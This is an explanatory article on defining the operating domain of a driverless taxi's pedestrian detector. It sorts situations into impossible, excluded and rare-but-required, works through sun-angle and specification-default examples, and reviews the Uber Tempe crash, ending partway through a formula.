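# Separating impossible situations from rare but required ones in the operating domain of an AI perception system

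## What is an operating domain, and which situations does it have to sort?

The operating domain of an automated system is the set of conditions its designers built it to work in. For a driverless car, these include road types, geographic area, time of day, weather and traffic. The term in engineering standards is operational design domain, or ODD. Only a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions, which the industry calls level 5 automation, would need no such limits.

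When designers define an operating domain, they distinguish between situations that cannot arise where the car drives, situations that can arise but that they leave out, and very rare situations that the car must still handle. The car's perception system consists of the sensors and learned models that turn raw data into a list of the objects, lanes and traffic signals around the vehicle. The sorting affects this system most because what a learned model can recognise depends heavily on the examples its developers collected.

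### A pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a single city at 52 degrees north. One component detects pedestrians in images from the cars' cameras. It takes an image, which is a grid of pixels with colour values, and outputs a list of rectangles, each with a position and a score for how likely it is to contain a pedestrian. Other software tracks the rectangles from one image to the next and decides whether the car should brake.

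This detector learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples rather than from a written definition. Developers gather street images, human annotators draw a rectangle around every person, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its rectangles match the human ones closely enough. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the properties of such a network emerge from training, and that engineers cannot formally analyse or interpret most of them. Their example is the electric scooter, which dataset builders did not foresee and which is missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained on those datasets would generally label a scooter rider a pedestrian, even though the rider moves much faster than pedestrians do.

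### Operating domain and operating environment

The car industry commonly accepts the definition of an operating domain in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including but not limited to restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* adds the example of a driverless vehicle restricted to a set area, daylight and speeds of up to 25 miles per hour.

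The taxi company might write that its cars drive on mapped city streets but never on motorways, by day and by night, in dry weather or in light rain below 2.5 mm per hour. Heavier rain still falls on the city, so it is part of the operating environment, which is everything the vehicle can meet where the company deploys it, whether or not anyone designed for it. The corresponding term in *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), the international standard on specifying operating domains, is "target operational domain". BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes the same term in its vocabulary and notes that the place of deployment may have conditions outside the operating domain.

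ISO is not quite consistent about how the operating domain relates to the environment. In one passage, it describes the environment as often larger than the operating domain and says that in practice no written domain will cover everything met in deployment. In a later passage, it says the operating domain can generally be expected to contain the whole environment. The first passage is most likely a description and the second a goal. A city council buying a taxi service can require every bidder's operating domain to cover its streets, but the winning bidder's cars will still meet situations that nobody wrote down. ISO therefore wants an objective boundary between the operating domain and what lies outside it, and a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing or stopping safely, for when the car is outside.

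Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE's wording leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and never relates the operating domain to the wider domain of which it is a part. Shakeri's remedy uses sets. Take the parameters that describe the conditions, such as road type or rainfall, and let D₁ be the set of values the first can take, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. The wider domain is the product

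OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

which contains every combination of one value per parameter. A specification is a list of statements about the parameters, and the operating domain is the subset of combinations that make all the statements true. With three road types and a yes-or-no parameter for the presence of a pedestrian there are six combinations. A specification that demands a motorway and no pedestrian picks out one of them.

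This makes "inside" and "outside" exact for anything the parameters can express. It leaves open which combinations can occur, because a product of value lists also contains combinations that will never occur on any street. If air temperature and snowfall are added as parameters, for example, the set includes heavy snow at 35 °C. Aviation engineers start from a smaller set that excludes such combinations. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) uses a definition of the wider domain that covers "all foreseeable operating conditions" in which the product has to fulfil its missions. The operating domain then allocates those requirements to the system.

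### Can it occur, how often, and must the car handle it?

Discussions of operating domains often merge the questions of whether a situation can occur, how often it does, and whether the system must handle it. The first two are questions of fact about the city, but the designers decide the third, within any legal limits.

Let E be the set of situations that can occur in the operating environment, and let P assign each kind of situation its exposure, the share of operating time in which a car meets it. An impossible situation lies outside E, while a rare one lies inside E but has low exposure. A situation can have zero probability and still be possible, because parameters such as rainfall vary continuously. The probability of exactly 1.7312 mm per hour is zero, but rain can fall at that rate as it increases from 1.7 to 1.8. A value counts as impossible when some range around it also has zero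 probability. The remaining values form the support of the distribution, which is close to E.

The developers observe neither E nor P. Abrecht and colleagues note that they have only a sample, the training and test data, which may differ systematically from the world. A year of driving logs might contain no image taken under a sun directly overhead and no image of a parachutist landing in the road. At 52 degrees north the sun is never directly overhead, but a parachutist could land in the road. Developers could not learn this difference by collecting more logs. E also changes, as it did when scooters arrived.

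How often a situation occurs also doesn't determine whether a system must handle it. Night makes up about half the hours in a year, yet it is outside the domain of the daylight-only vehicle in the glossary example. Wheelchair users are far fewer than people on foot, but a city taxi has to detect them. Safety engineers usually define risk as exposure multiplied by severity. Abrecht and colleagues note that, by this measure, a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one.

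Shakeri's worked example shows how easy it is to confuse the questions. The plain-language specification limits the system to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", but the formal version states that no pedestrian is present. The prohibition is a legal rule, and drivers do get out of broken-down cars. When a driver walks along the hard shoulder, the automated car has left its operating domain, and it needs a working pedestrian detector to recognise this. Gyllenhammar argues more generally, in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, that assuming other road users follow the rules may make a design unsafe.

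### Four classes of situation

Standards and laws now rely on operating domains, but *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the research, found many open challenges and few established methods. The four classes below are a working division and do not come from any standard. They leave out ordinary situations, such as an adult crossing a dry street in the afternoon, because nobody disputes that these belong in the domain.

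| Class | Example for the taxi's detector | Can it occur? | Must the detector handle it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A pedestrian under a sun directly overhead | No | No | A reason that others can check |
| Excluded by restriction | A person on a motorway, seen at motorway speed | Yes | No, because the cars stay off motorways | Enforcement of the limit |
| Excluded by improbability | A parachutist landing in front of the car | Yes | No, because the designers judge it too unlikely | A number |
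| Rare but required | A wheelchair user crossing the street | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated performance |

The overhead sun is impossible for an astronomical reason. The sun's greatest height at noon is 90 degrees minus the latitude, plus the 23.4-degree tilt of the Earth's axis, which comes to 61.4 degrees at 52 degrees north. A person 1.7 m tall who stands on level ground in direct sunshine there always casts a shadow at least 0.9 m long, so the developers need no images of people without a shadow in full sun. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a related case in aviation. It uses "infeasible corner case" for data in which two or more parameters take extreme values that are each admissible alone, but which an aircraft could not reasonably meet together. Its example is an aircraft at zero speed at 15,000 feet,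 which is infeasible because no airport has a runway that high. This reason is weaker than the astronomical one because it depends on what people have built so far.

People do sometimes stand on motorways, but the company claims that its cars will never be there. It therefore has to show what keeps them away, for instance routing software that rejects any route containing a motorway, and evidence that the software works. According to the abstract of *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, a restricted domain narrows what the designers have to prove, but to complete the proof they must also ensure that the system does not leave the domain. Some limits, such as those on weather, are harder to enforce than limits on road type. A dispatcher can keep taxis in the depot on a wet morning, but heavy rain can also start in the middle of a trip. Under guidance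 from the University of York, developers should show for such limits that the vehicle detects when the defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state.

Nothing prevents the parachutist from appearing. The company has only judged the event too unlikely to design for. Even if nobody on the team has ever seen a parachutist, that judgement is worth little without an estimated rate, the data behind the estimate and a threshold to compare the rate with.

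The company has to produce test results specifically for wheelchair users. If one in every thousand people in the test images uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses all of them but finds everyone else, its overall detection rate is still 99.9 per cent. Abrecht and colleagues warn that average scores can hide such failures, especially when the test set consists mostly of common cases, and they recommend evaluating slices of the data separately. They also expect failures to be more likely in rare cases like this one, because a detector may be less accurate on kinds of object that seldom appear in its training set.

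The four kinds of evidence take very different amounts of work to produce. Giving a good reason takes an afternoon, while demonstrating performance on a rare kind of pedestrian may take months of data collection. Designers under pressure therefore have an incentive to call a rare situation improbable, or an improbable one impossible. A reviewer can counter this by asking for the evidence required for the class claimed in each case.

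### Handling or declaring out every combination

Koopman and Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, published in the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, gave an early and influential list of what such a sorting has to cover. They start from the premise that machine learning breaks the usual chain of software validation, in which engineers trace each requirement to a test. Because training data replaces a conventional design process, validators must at least make sure that the data and the tests cover all relevant operating conditions.

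Koopman and Fratrik describe what is relevant along four axes: the operating domain, the objects and events that the vehicle must detect and respond to, the manoeuvres it performs, and the faults and limitations it has to manage. A situation is a combination across all four. For the taxi, one combination might be light rain at night, a child running into the road, a right turn, and mud on one camera. Ten entries per axis would give 10,000 combinations, and their lists are longer. The entries include parades, draft animals, people directing traffic, smashed insects on a sensor and low-flying aircraft. Koopman and Fratrik note that a human driver would reasonably be expected to handle most of these.

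Koopman and Fratrik require designers to address every combination, either by ensuring that the system handles it or by declaring it outside the intended domain. Designers can't dismiss a combination just by calling it unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely things happen frequently to some vehicle. If they rely on improbability, they must justify it rigorously. Koopman and Fratrik also want the description of the domain to include the expected distribution of its elements and to note which are "rare but in-scope" and which lie outside. Their examples of the rare but in-scope are toll booths and police traffic stops. A taxi must pull over when a police officer waves it to the kerb, even if it has driven for months without being stopped.

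In the terms used above, the paper's "declared outside" covers three classes: situations that cannot occur, situations that the operator keeps the system away from, and situations too improbable to design for. The paper asks for a justification only for the last class and sets no threshold for it. The system must still recognise and mitigate any excursion beyond the domain, which is difficult for a detector that was never trained on examples of the excluded situation.

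"Every combination" is hard to take literally. Koopman and Fratrik concede that their lists are almost certainly incomplete, that the axes are not independent, and that some combinations may be dangerous even when designers have dealt with each factor separately. Abrecht and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that an operating domain can only be a coarse description in human terms, because the possibilities at the level of pixels are practically infinite and nobody can list all the properties of the world that matter. "Adult crossing, night, light rain" is one entry in a specification, but it covers an endless variety of images, with different coats, umbrellas, reflections and parked vans. Designers can sort the entries, but they depend on sampling to cover the variety within each one. Abrecht and colleagues advise recording under many different real conditions, so that details nobody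 thought to specify get into the data by chance. Specifications also differ in whether an unlisted condition is allowed or forbidden.

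## When can a situation be called impossible?

Designers call a situation impossible on several grounds, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest: the meaning of words, physics, the layout of the city, the rules of the road, and sometimes only the fact that nobody on the team has encountered the situation.

### Definitions

Some combinations are impossible because of what the words in them mean. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *ComOpT*, describe a tool that composes traffic scenes for testing driving software out of short lists of weather types, road shapes and manoeuvres. Users of the tool first state which combinations cannot occur. One example is a left turn on a straight road, which Li and colleagues rule out with a formula:

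road straight → ¬ left turn

The formula means that if the road is straight, the car does not turn left. In this vocabulary, a left turn happens at a junction, and a straight road has no junction. Therefore, no observation could refute the formula, and it holds until somebody changes the vocabulary.

A definition only determines how people label events, though. Cars turn left off straight roads into driveways and petrol stations, crossing the pavement, where a pedestrian detector has to work. If the developers count the mouth of a driveway as a junction, the formula still holds and the driveway gets its own entry in the list of road shapes. Otherwise the manoeuvre has no label, and tests built from the labels will never include it.

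A list of weather values can also leave out situations that occur in reality. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tests neural networks that steer a car, partly in a simulator, and describes each simulated scene by 32 attributes. The weather attribute must be exactly one of sunny, rainy or snowy. Sunshine during a shower is therefore impossible in this vocabulary, although it happens on real streets and can fill a camera image with glare from the wet road. A reviewer can refute this kind of impossibility claim by finding a real event that the vocabulary cannot describe, for example by trying to label everything in an hour of street video.

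### Geometry and physical law

Claims from physics are about the world itself. The 61.4-degree limit on the sun in the taxi company's city is one of them, and it is the midsummer case of a formula that covers every day of the year. According to PVEducation's *Solar Radiation on a Tilted Surface*, a page from a teaching site on solar cells, the sun's height above the horizon is

α = 90° − φ + δ

at noon, where φ is the latitude of the place and δ is the sun's declination, meaning the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead that day. NOAA's *Solar Calculator Glossary*, published by the US ocean and weather agency, gives the range of the declination as −23.44° at the northern winter solstice to +23.44° at the summer solstice.

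Gothenburg in Sweden lies at 57.7 degrees north. The noon sun there reaches 90 − 57.7 + 23.4 = 55.7 degrees above the horizon at midsummer, but only 90 − 57.7 − 23.4 = 8.9 degrees at the winter solstice. By the same calculation, it is much higher on both dates in San Antonio, Texas, at 29.4 degrees north. The table also gives the length of the shadow a 1.7 m tall person casts on level ground.

| | Gothenburg | San Antonio |
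|---|---|---|
| Noon sun, summer solstice | 55.7° | 84.0° |
| Shadow | 1.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Noon sun, winter solstice | 8.9° | 37.2° |
| Shadow | 10.9 m | 2.2 m |

The sun cannot reach 70 degrees above the horizon in Gothenburg, but in San Antonio it reaches that height every day from mid-April to late August. A noon sun at 9 degrees is ordinary in Gothenburg around the winter solstice but impossible in San Antonio. A company that expands from one city to the other and reuses its list of impossible situations will therefore rule out some situations that occur in the new city and allow some that cannot.

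In San Antonio, the sun cannot be 9 degrees above the horizon at noon, but it passes through that height every morning and evening. It takes about three quarters of an hour to climb that far after sunrise. Since the time of day isn't visible in the pixels, the developers can drop the noon case from their tests but still need pictures of people in low sun.

"Noon" also needs a definition. The formula uses solar noon, which NOAA defines as the time when the sun crosses the observer's meridian, the north-south line through the place. In San Antonio, because of the time zone and daylight saving, solar noon comes about half an hour after 12:00 clock time in winter and about an hour and a half after it in summer. At 12:00 clock time on the summer solstice, the sun there is only about 68 degrees above the horizon. A constraint that takes the hour from the car's clock and the sun's height from the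 formula would classify that real scene as impossible.

None of this will change during the life of a taxi service, because the tilt of the Earth's axis drifts by only about a hundredth of a degree in a century. Since the sun has width and a city extends from north to south, a careful designer would round Gothenburg's limit up to about 57 degrees and keep it there.

The calculation can still mislead, because it gives the sun's position, while the detector's image depends on where the light comes from. A vertical glass facade reflects sunlight at the same angle above the horizon but can reverse its compass direction. At noon in Gothenburg, a south-facing pane across the street reflects glare towards cars from due north, where the sun never appears in that city.

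A leaning pane also changes the height of the reflected sun, by twice the angle of the lean. Suppose the midsummer noon sun stands at 55.7 degrees behind a person who faces a pane leaning 7.2 degrees out over the street. The reflection then appears at 55.7 + 2 × 7.2 = 70.1 degrees, a height the first calculation had ruled out. The reflected beam can cast a shadow only 0.6 m long, half the shortest one in the table for Gothenburg. In San Antonio, a pane leaning back by 14.2 degrees lowers the reflection of the winter noon sun from 37.2 to 8.8 degrees.

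The statement about the sun remains true in each case. The designers' mistake was to use the sun's height as a proxy for the direction of the light. Other physical claims can fail in the same way when a second cause produces an image that the claim seemed to rule out. For example, no pedestrian is three storeys tall, but an advertisement on a building can show one that size.

### What the city contains

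Li and colleagues also want their tool to leave out combinations that do not exist in the area under test, such as a roundabout with pedestrian crossings when the map has none. Whether a combination exists depends on the city, and a map search can check it. Their tool identifies road shapes by the angles between the roads. In their example, it classifies a junction with angles of 181.7, 90.1 and 88.2 degrees as a T-junction because they are close to the ideal 180, 90 and 90. If a search for roundabouts with crossings finds none, the designers can give that result as their reason for excluding the combination, and others can repeat the search.

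A claim that a place rules out a situation is only as reliable as the map and its date. A road crew can paint a crossing at a roundabout in a morning, and temporary crossings appear overnight at roadworks. "No trams in a city without tracks" is more reliable, because laying track takes years and the city announces it. But the lack of tracks only stops trams from running. A lorry can still carry a museum tram through the city, with people walking beside it. Claims about a place therefore need a date and a person responsible for rechecking them, at intervals that match how fast the relevant feature can change.

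Li and colleagues note in a footnote that users can also block the tool from proposing a scene again if it turns out not to be realisable. This saves testing effort, but the scene may be unrealisable only because of the simulator or the piece of map that the tool searched. Designers should not list a blocked scene as impossible on the street unless they have a separate reason to do so.

### Rules and custom

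A rule such as "no pedestrians on a motorway" makes a situation rarer but doesn't make it impossible, since one person who breaks the rule or is exempt from it is a counterexample. Stranded drivers sometimes end up on foot on motorways, and police officers and road workers walk there lawfully. Rules can also change, either through legislation on a known date or, in the case of custom, without any announcement.

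Designers easily lose sight of this when they keep rules and physics in one list. Ul Haq and colleagues write that the constraints on their simulated scenes "mostly capture the physical limitations and traffic rules". Their example is that a vehicle cannot go faster than 20 km/h on a steep curved road. That sounds like physics, but a short calculation suggests otherwise. The highest speed at which a car can hold a level bend of radius r is

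v = √(μgr)

where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With μ at about 0.8 for dry asphalt and a tight bend of 15 m radius, v comes to 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h. A slope changes the figure somewhat, but on a dry road a driver in a hurry could still take the bend well above 20 km/h.

The constraint does little harm when used to set up sensible simulations, but it would be false if the taxi company copied it into a list of the situations its cars can encounter.

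### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

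Uber had limited its tests in the area to mapped routes, non-highway roads and speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h). It excluded heavy rain and snow but did not restrict lighting conditions. The scene was within these limits, with the car travelling at about 45 mph on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lighting.

The assumption that mattered was in the software that predicted where other road users would go. It classified each detected object and then, for most classes, assigned it a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. Unknown objects got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing got no goal either, though the software could predict a path across the road from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the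 object's past positions.

The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. NTSB reconstructed what it did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
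| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The car was about 107 m from the woman when its radar first detected her. From 45 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s², the hardest the software allowed, stops in about 29 m once the brakes are fully on. The car had enough room to stop, but the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until the last second and a half.

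The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, where she was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB gave two slightly different accounts of how much the missing goal contributed. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the case file, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and attributes even the failure to classify her to that omission. The final report is more cautious and lists the omission alongside two other problems, the wrong classifications and the discarded history.

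The final report's version fits the table better. A crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped while the software classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. But its goals for those classes also came from the rules of the road, under which vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. The sensors were recording a person moving across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded that evidence and assumed she would move as those rules required.

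Uber had reason to expect people to cross the road between junctions. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people doing this. Their training covered it. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day on a 500-foot stretch of the road, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. Signs on the central reservation prohibited crossing, but it also had brick paving that looked like a footpath. A designer who consulted only the accident statistics would have found no pedestrian injuries there in ten years.

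The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including its failure to classify the woman and predict her path. The NTSB expected a system under development to have such limitations, but faulted Uber for having too few safeguards to catch the failures.

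After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and to keep an object's history when its class changed. According to the NTSB technical report, Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the newer software. The company reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and it included many changes at once, so we can't tell from it how much the new goal contributed.

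The city added signs, which work only on people who obey them. It also replaced the brick paving with rocks, which make it physically harder, but not impossible, to walk there.

### Never having seen it

The weakest ground for calling a situation impossible is that nobody has recorded it. The real driving data that Ul Haq and colleagues used contains only sunny weather. Nobody would conclude from this that rain is impossible, because everyone knows about rain from elsewhere and can guess that the cameras ran on fine days. Designers have no such knowledge about less familiar situations, such as a person on stilts or a child inside a cardboard box, so they give the absence of records more weight than they should.

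A claim that a situation is impossible because it has never been observed can be overturned by a single sighting, and new things keep appearing, as electric scooters did. At best, a long and varied record shows that a situation is infrequent, which makes it a candidate for exclusion by improbability.

### A test for reviewers

If designers call a situation impossible in a safety document, a reviewer can ask them what mechanism prevents it, then look for ways around that mechanism. The mechanism must work even if people want the situation to happen. The Earth's tilt qualifies because people can't change it. Signs and habits don't qualify because people can ignore them, nor does a database with no recorded cases, since a lack of records doesn't prevent anything.

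The search for counterexamples works best when the claim describes what the camera would receive. In the taxi company's city, at 52 degrees north, the search finds no counterexample to "The sun is never above 62 degrees", but leaning glass is a counterexample to "Light never reaches a pedestrian from above 62 degrees". The company therefore has to keep steep light in its operating domain unless it can justify leaving it out on other grounds. The cases above suggest also looking for events that the vocabulary cannot express, people who break the rule or are exempt from it, and changes in the city since the date of the map. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, so it helps if the search includes people who know the streets and did not write the claim.

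Suppose the company claims that nobody can cross a certain dual carriageway between its junctions. If it relies on a row of signs to keep people off, the claim fails, and the detector must handle people crossing there, as in Tempe. If it relies on a fence, the reviewer walks along it and looks for gates, gaps and places low enough to climb. A teenager can probably get over it. If so, a person on that carriageway is rare but possible, and the company still has to decide whether its detector must handle one.

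## How is the boundary written down, and what happens to anything it does not mention?

Designers record what is inside the operating domain in a specification with two layers: a list of parameters with the values each may take, and a set of constraints that link the parameters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls these layers the taxonomy and the ontology. In ISO's example of a constraint, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only up to 40 km/h in rain. A specification also needs a rule for conditions that appear in neither layer.

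### Parameters and constraints

Suppose the taxi company describes daytime driving by the date and the sun's height above the horizon. Over a year, the sun's height in its city takes every value between 0 and 61.4 degrees, so the designers might write:

1 January ≤ date ≤ 31 December

0° ≤ sun height ≤ 61.4°

On a chart, these two ranges form a rectangle that contains every pairing of a date with a height. One of its corners pairs late December with a sun at 61.4 degrees. Both values are ordinary by themselves, but on 21 December the sun in this city climbs no higher than 14.6 degrees. The designers can cut off the impossible part with a constraint built from the noon formula:

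sun height ≤ 38° + δ(date)

Here δ is the sun's declination and 38 is 90 minus the latitude. The declination averages about zero over a year, so the noon sun's average height is about 38 degrees, or 62 per cent of the maximum of 61.4. The other 38 per cent of the rectangle cannot occur, and a tool that drew test cases evenly from the ranges would waste more than a third of them. The waste grows with the number of parameters. With five unrelated pairs like this one, only 9 per cent of the resulting ten-dimensional box would be possible.

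Engineers need constraints in a form that software can apply. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released a format called OpenODD that combines taxonomies with rules for including and excluding conditions. Engineers can write a specification as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM requires a specification to place every situation either inside or outside the operating domain. One example in the paper allows speeds up to 80 km/h in general but only 40 km/h in heavy fog.

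The fog limit has the same logical form as the sun limit, but someone chose it. A taxi can physically drive at 70 km/h in heavy fog, although doing so takes it outside its operating domain. The sun cannot reach 61 degrees in this city in December, so a taxi that reports it has a faulty clock or sensor. The software classifies both cases as "outside", so designers who store only the rule lose the distinction between impossible and prohibited situations, along with the evidence for it. Engineers who adapt the specification to another city also need to know which limits depend on latitude, so designers should write a reason next to each constraint.

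Constraints can also include time limits, and ISO allows a boundary such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. For the taxi company, whose limit is 2.5 mm of rain per hour, such a clause would give a car caught in a downpour time to reach a safe place to stop. It would also bring heavy rain into the operating domain, because the car still has to detect pedestrians during those two minutes.

### Conditions that nobody listed

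The taxi company's specification covers road types, time of day and rain, but not smoke. If wildfire smoke drifts over the city on a dry afternoon, whether the cars are still inside their operating domain depends on the specification's default. A restrictive specification excludes any condition it doesn't mention, while a permissive one includes it.

ISO lists the "type of definition mode" among the points that the format of a specification has to cover. It lets designers omit parameters that are irrelevant to their system, but what an omission means depends on the format. ASAM works this out in more detail, taking into account whether the condition appears in the taxonomy on which the specification is based:

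| Where smoke appears | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| In the taxonomy but not in the specification | Outside | Inside |
| In neither | Outside | Outside |
| In neither at first, but later added to the taxonomy | Outside | Inside |

ASAM's sample taxonomy lists smoke under particulates. If the taxi company uses that taxonomy with a permissive default, it has promised that its detector finds pedestrians in smoke, even though nobody decided to promise this and the developers may have no training images of smoke. The cars keep driving in smoke because the specification doesn't exclude it.

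A permissive specification can also come to cover more conditions without anyone editing it. ASAM gives the example of a taxonomy with four strengths of rainfall, from low to thunderstorm. If the taxonomy's maintainers later add cloudbursts, every permissive specification based on it will include them unless the specification's designers have excluded them. ASAM also quotes a 2020 report in which Catapult, a British research organisation, objects that a permissive definition leaves it unclear whether the vehicle may meet a condition that the taxonomy does not model.

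A restrictive default fits SAE's definition of an operating domain better, since nobody can design a car specifically for a condition they did not foresee. ASAM recommends it for the specification as a whole. Its drawback is lost service, because the cars have to stop for smoke, even a thin haze the detector would have coped with, and for everything else the designers forgot. ASAM's sample taxonomy puts drizzle under particulates, along with fog and volcanic ash, rather than under rainfall. If the taxi company adopted it and listed only light rain, its cars would have to stop in drizzle. A restrictive specification also depends on checks during operation, because a car that cannot recognise smoke will drive on under either default.

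Designers can accidentally include unmentioned conditions in a restrictive specification, because under ISO's rules a general term includes everything that falls under it. If the company writes "rain" instead of "rain below 2.5 mm per hour", it includes cloudbursts. If it writes "particulates" to cover fog, it also includes smoke. Under a similar ISO rule, naming a zone, such as a mapped area of the city, includes everything inside it that isn't explicitly excluded. ISO notes that a zone may already imply other parameters, such as weather and traffic. For a taxi service defined by an area on a map, the zone rule could therefore include smoke that a restrictive default would exclude. The company can avoid this conflict by stating in the specification whether smoke is included.

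A single default may not suit every part of a specification. In one ASAM example, engineers compare a vehicle's operating domain with the conditions a city expects vehicles to handle. The domain lists only sun and rain under weather, and ASAM treats this list as restrictive, concluding that the vehicle cannot operate in the city's fog and snow. The entry for road users is permissive because it names only cyclists, as an exception, and includes everyone else.

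This mixture makes sense for the taxi company too. The company should list the weather it accepts, because there are few kinds of weather and a car can wait for it to change. It should include every person on the street unless it has justified an exclusion, because no list can cover every kind of pedestrian. A restrictive list of adults, children and wheelchair users would put a person on stilts outside the operating domain, so missing them would not count as a detector failure.

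### Data categories from aviation

Aviation engineers have developed a finer vocabulary for data on either side of a boundary, including data that end up on the wrong side. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Fateh Kaakai and three co-authors, illustrates it with a learned model that works during take-off. The specification has two parameters, altitude (from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it) and speed (from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, which is 0.4 times the local speed of sound). Because too few take-offs from below sea level have been recorded, the designers restrict the model itself to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The examples in the table refer to this smaller domain.

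| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, inside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
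| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | The same point after a scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain only because the specification lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature left out |

Kaakai and colleagues define infeasible corner cases as data that are not part of the functional intent, which is a decision about what the product is for. Their example rests on a fact about the world, the lack of runways at 15,000 feet, but under their definition an infeasible situation need not be physically impossible. The taxi company could call driving at top speed in a dense crowd infeasible because its cars are not meant to drive that way, even though they could. "Infeasible" can therefore cover situations that are impossible, excluded by restriction or excluded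 by improbability, so a reviewer has to ask which reason applies.

The limit of Mach 0.4 is too low for some aircraft, because cargo planes with high take-off weights often exceed it during take-off. The designers may have meant to exclude cargo planes. If they missed the requirement, they will find out when cargo planes fly with the system, and they will have to raise the limit, to Mach 0.5 in the example. Until then, a cargo take-off at Mach 0.45 counts as an outlier, and nothing in the specification shows that the boundary is wrong rather than the data. The taxi company could make the same mistake by basing its maximum pedestrian speed on people walking, which would make a child sprinting after a ball an outlier.

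Smoke over the city is novelty data if the taxi company's specification has no parameter for it. The road type, hour and rainfall are all within range, so the afternoon looks nominal. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect novelties, because designers would have turned any feature they could detect into a parameter. But designers can overlook detectable features. Sensors can measure smoke, and the company lacks a parameter for it only because nobody thought of it. Kaakai and colleagues most emphasize a thorough search for parameters during development, which would help in either case.

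### Computing the boundary from recorded data

Experts usually write the specification early in development. Christensen and colleagues argue that this becomes difficult when parameters depend on each other in complicated ways, as weather parameters do. They instead compute the boundary from recorded conditions. Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter. For the taxi, a record might hold the rainfall, the sun's height and the traffic density at one moment.

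A simple way to turn points into a region is to take their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around them. A convex hull contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it can enclose conditions that never occur. In the taxi company's city, the noon sun is at 15 degrees on 1 January and at 53 degrees on 1 May. The straight line between these points passes through 29 degrees on 14 February, when the sun gets no higher than about 25 degrees.

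Christensen and colleagues instead place a kernel around each record, a smooth bump that has the value 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The kernel around record i has the value

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²)

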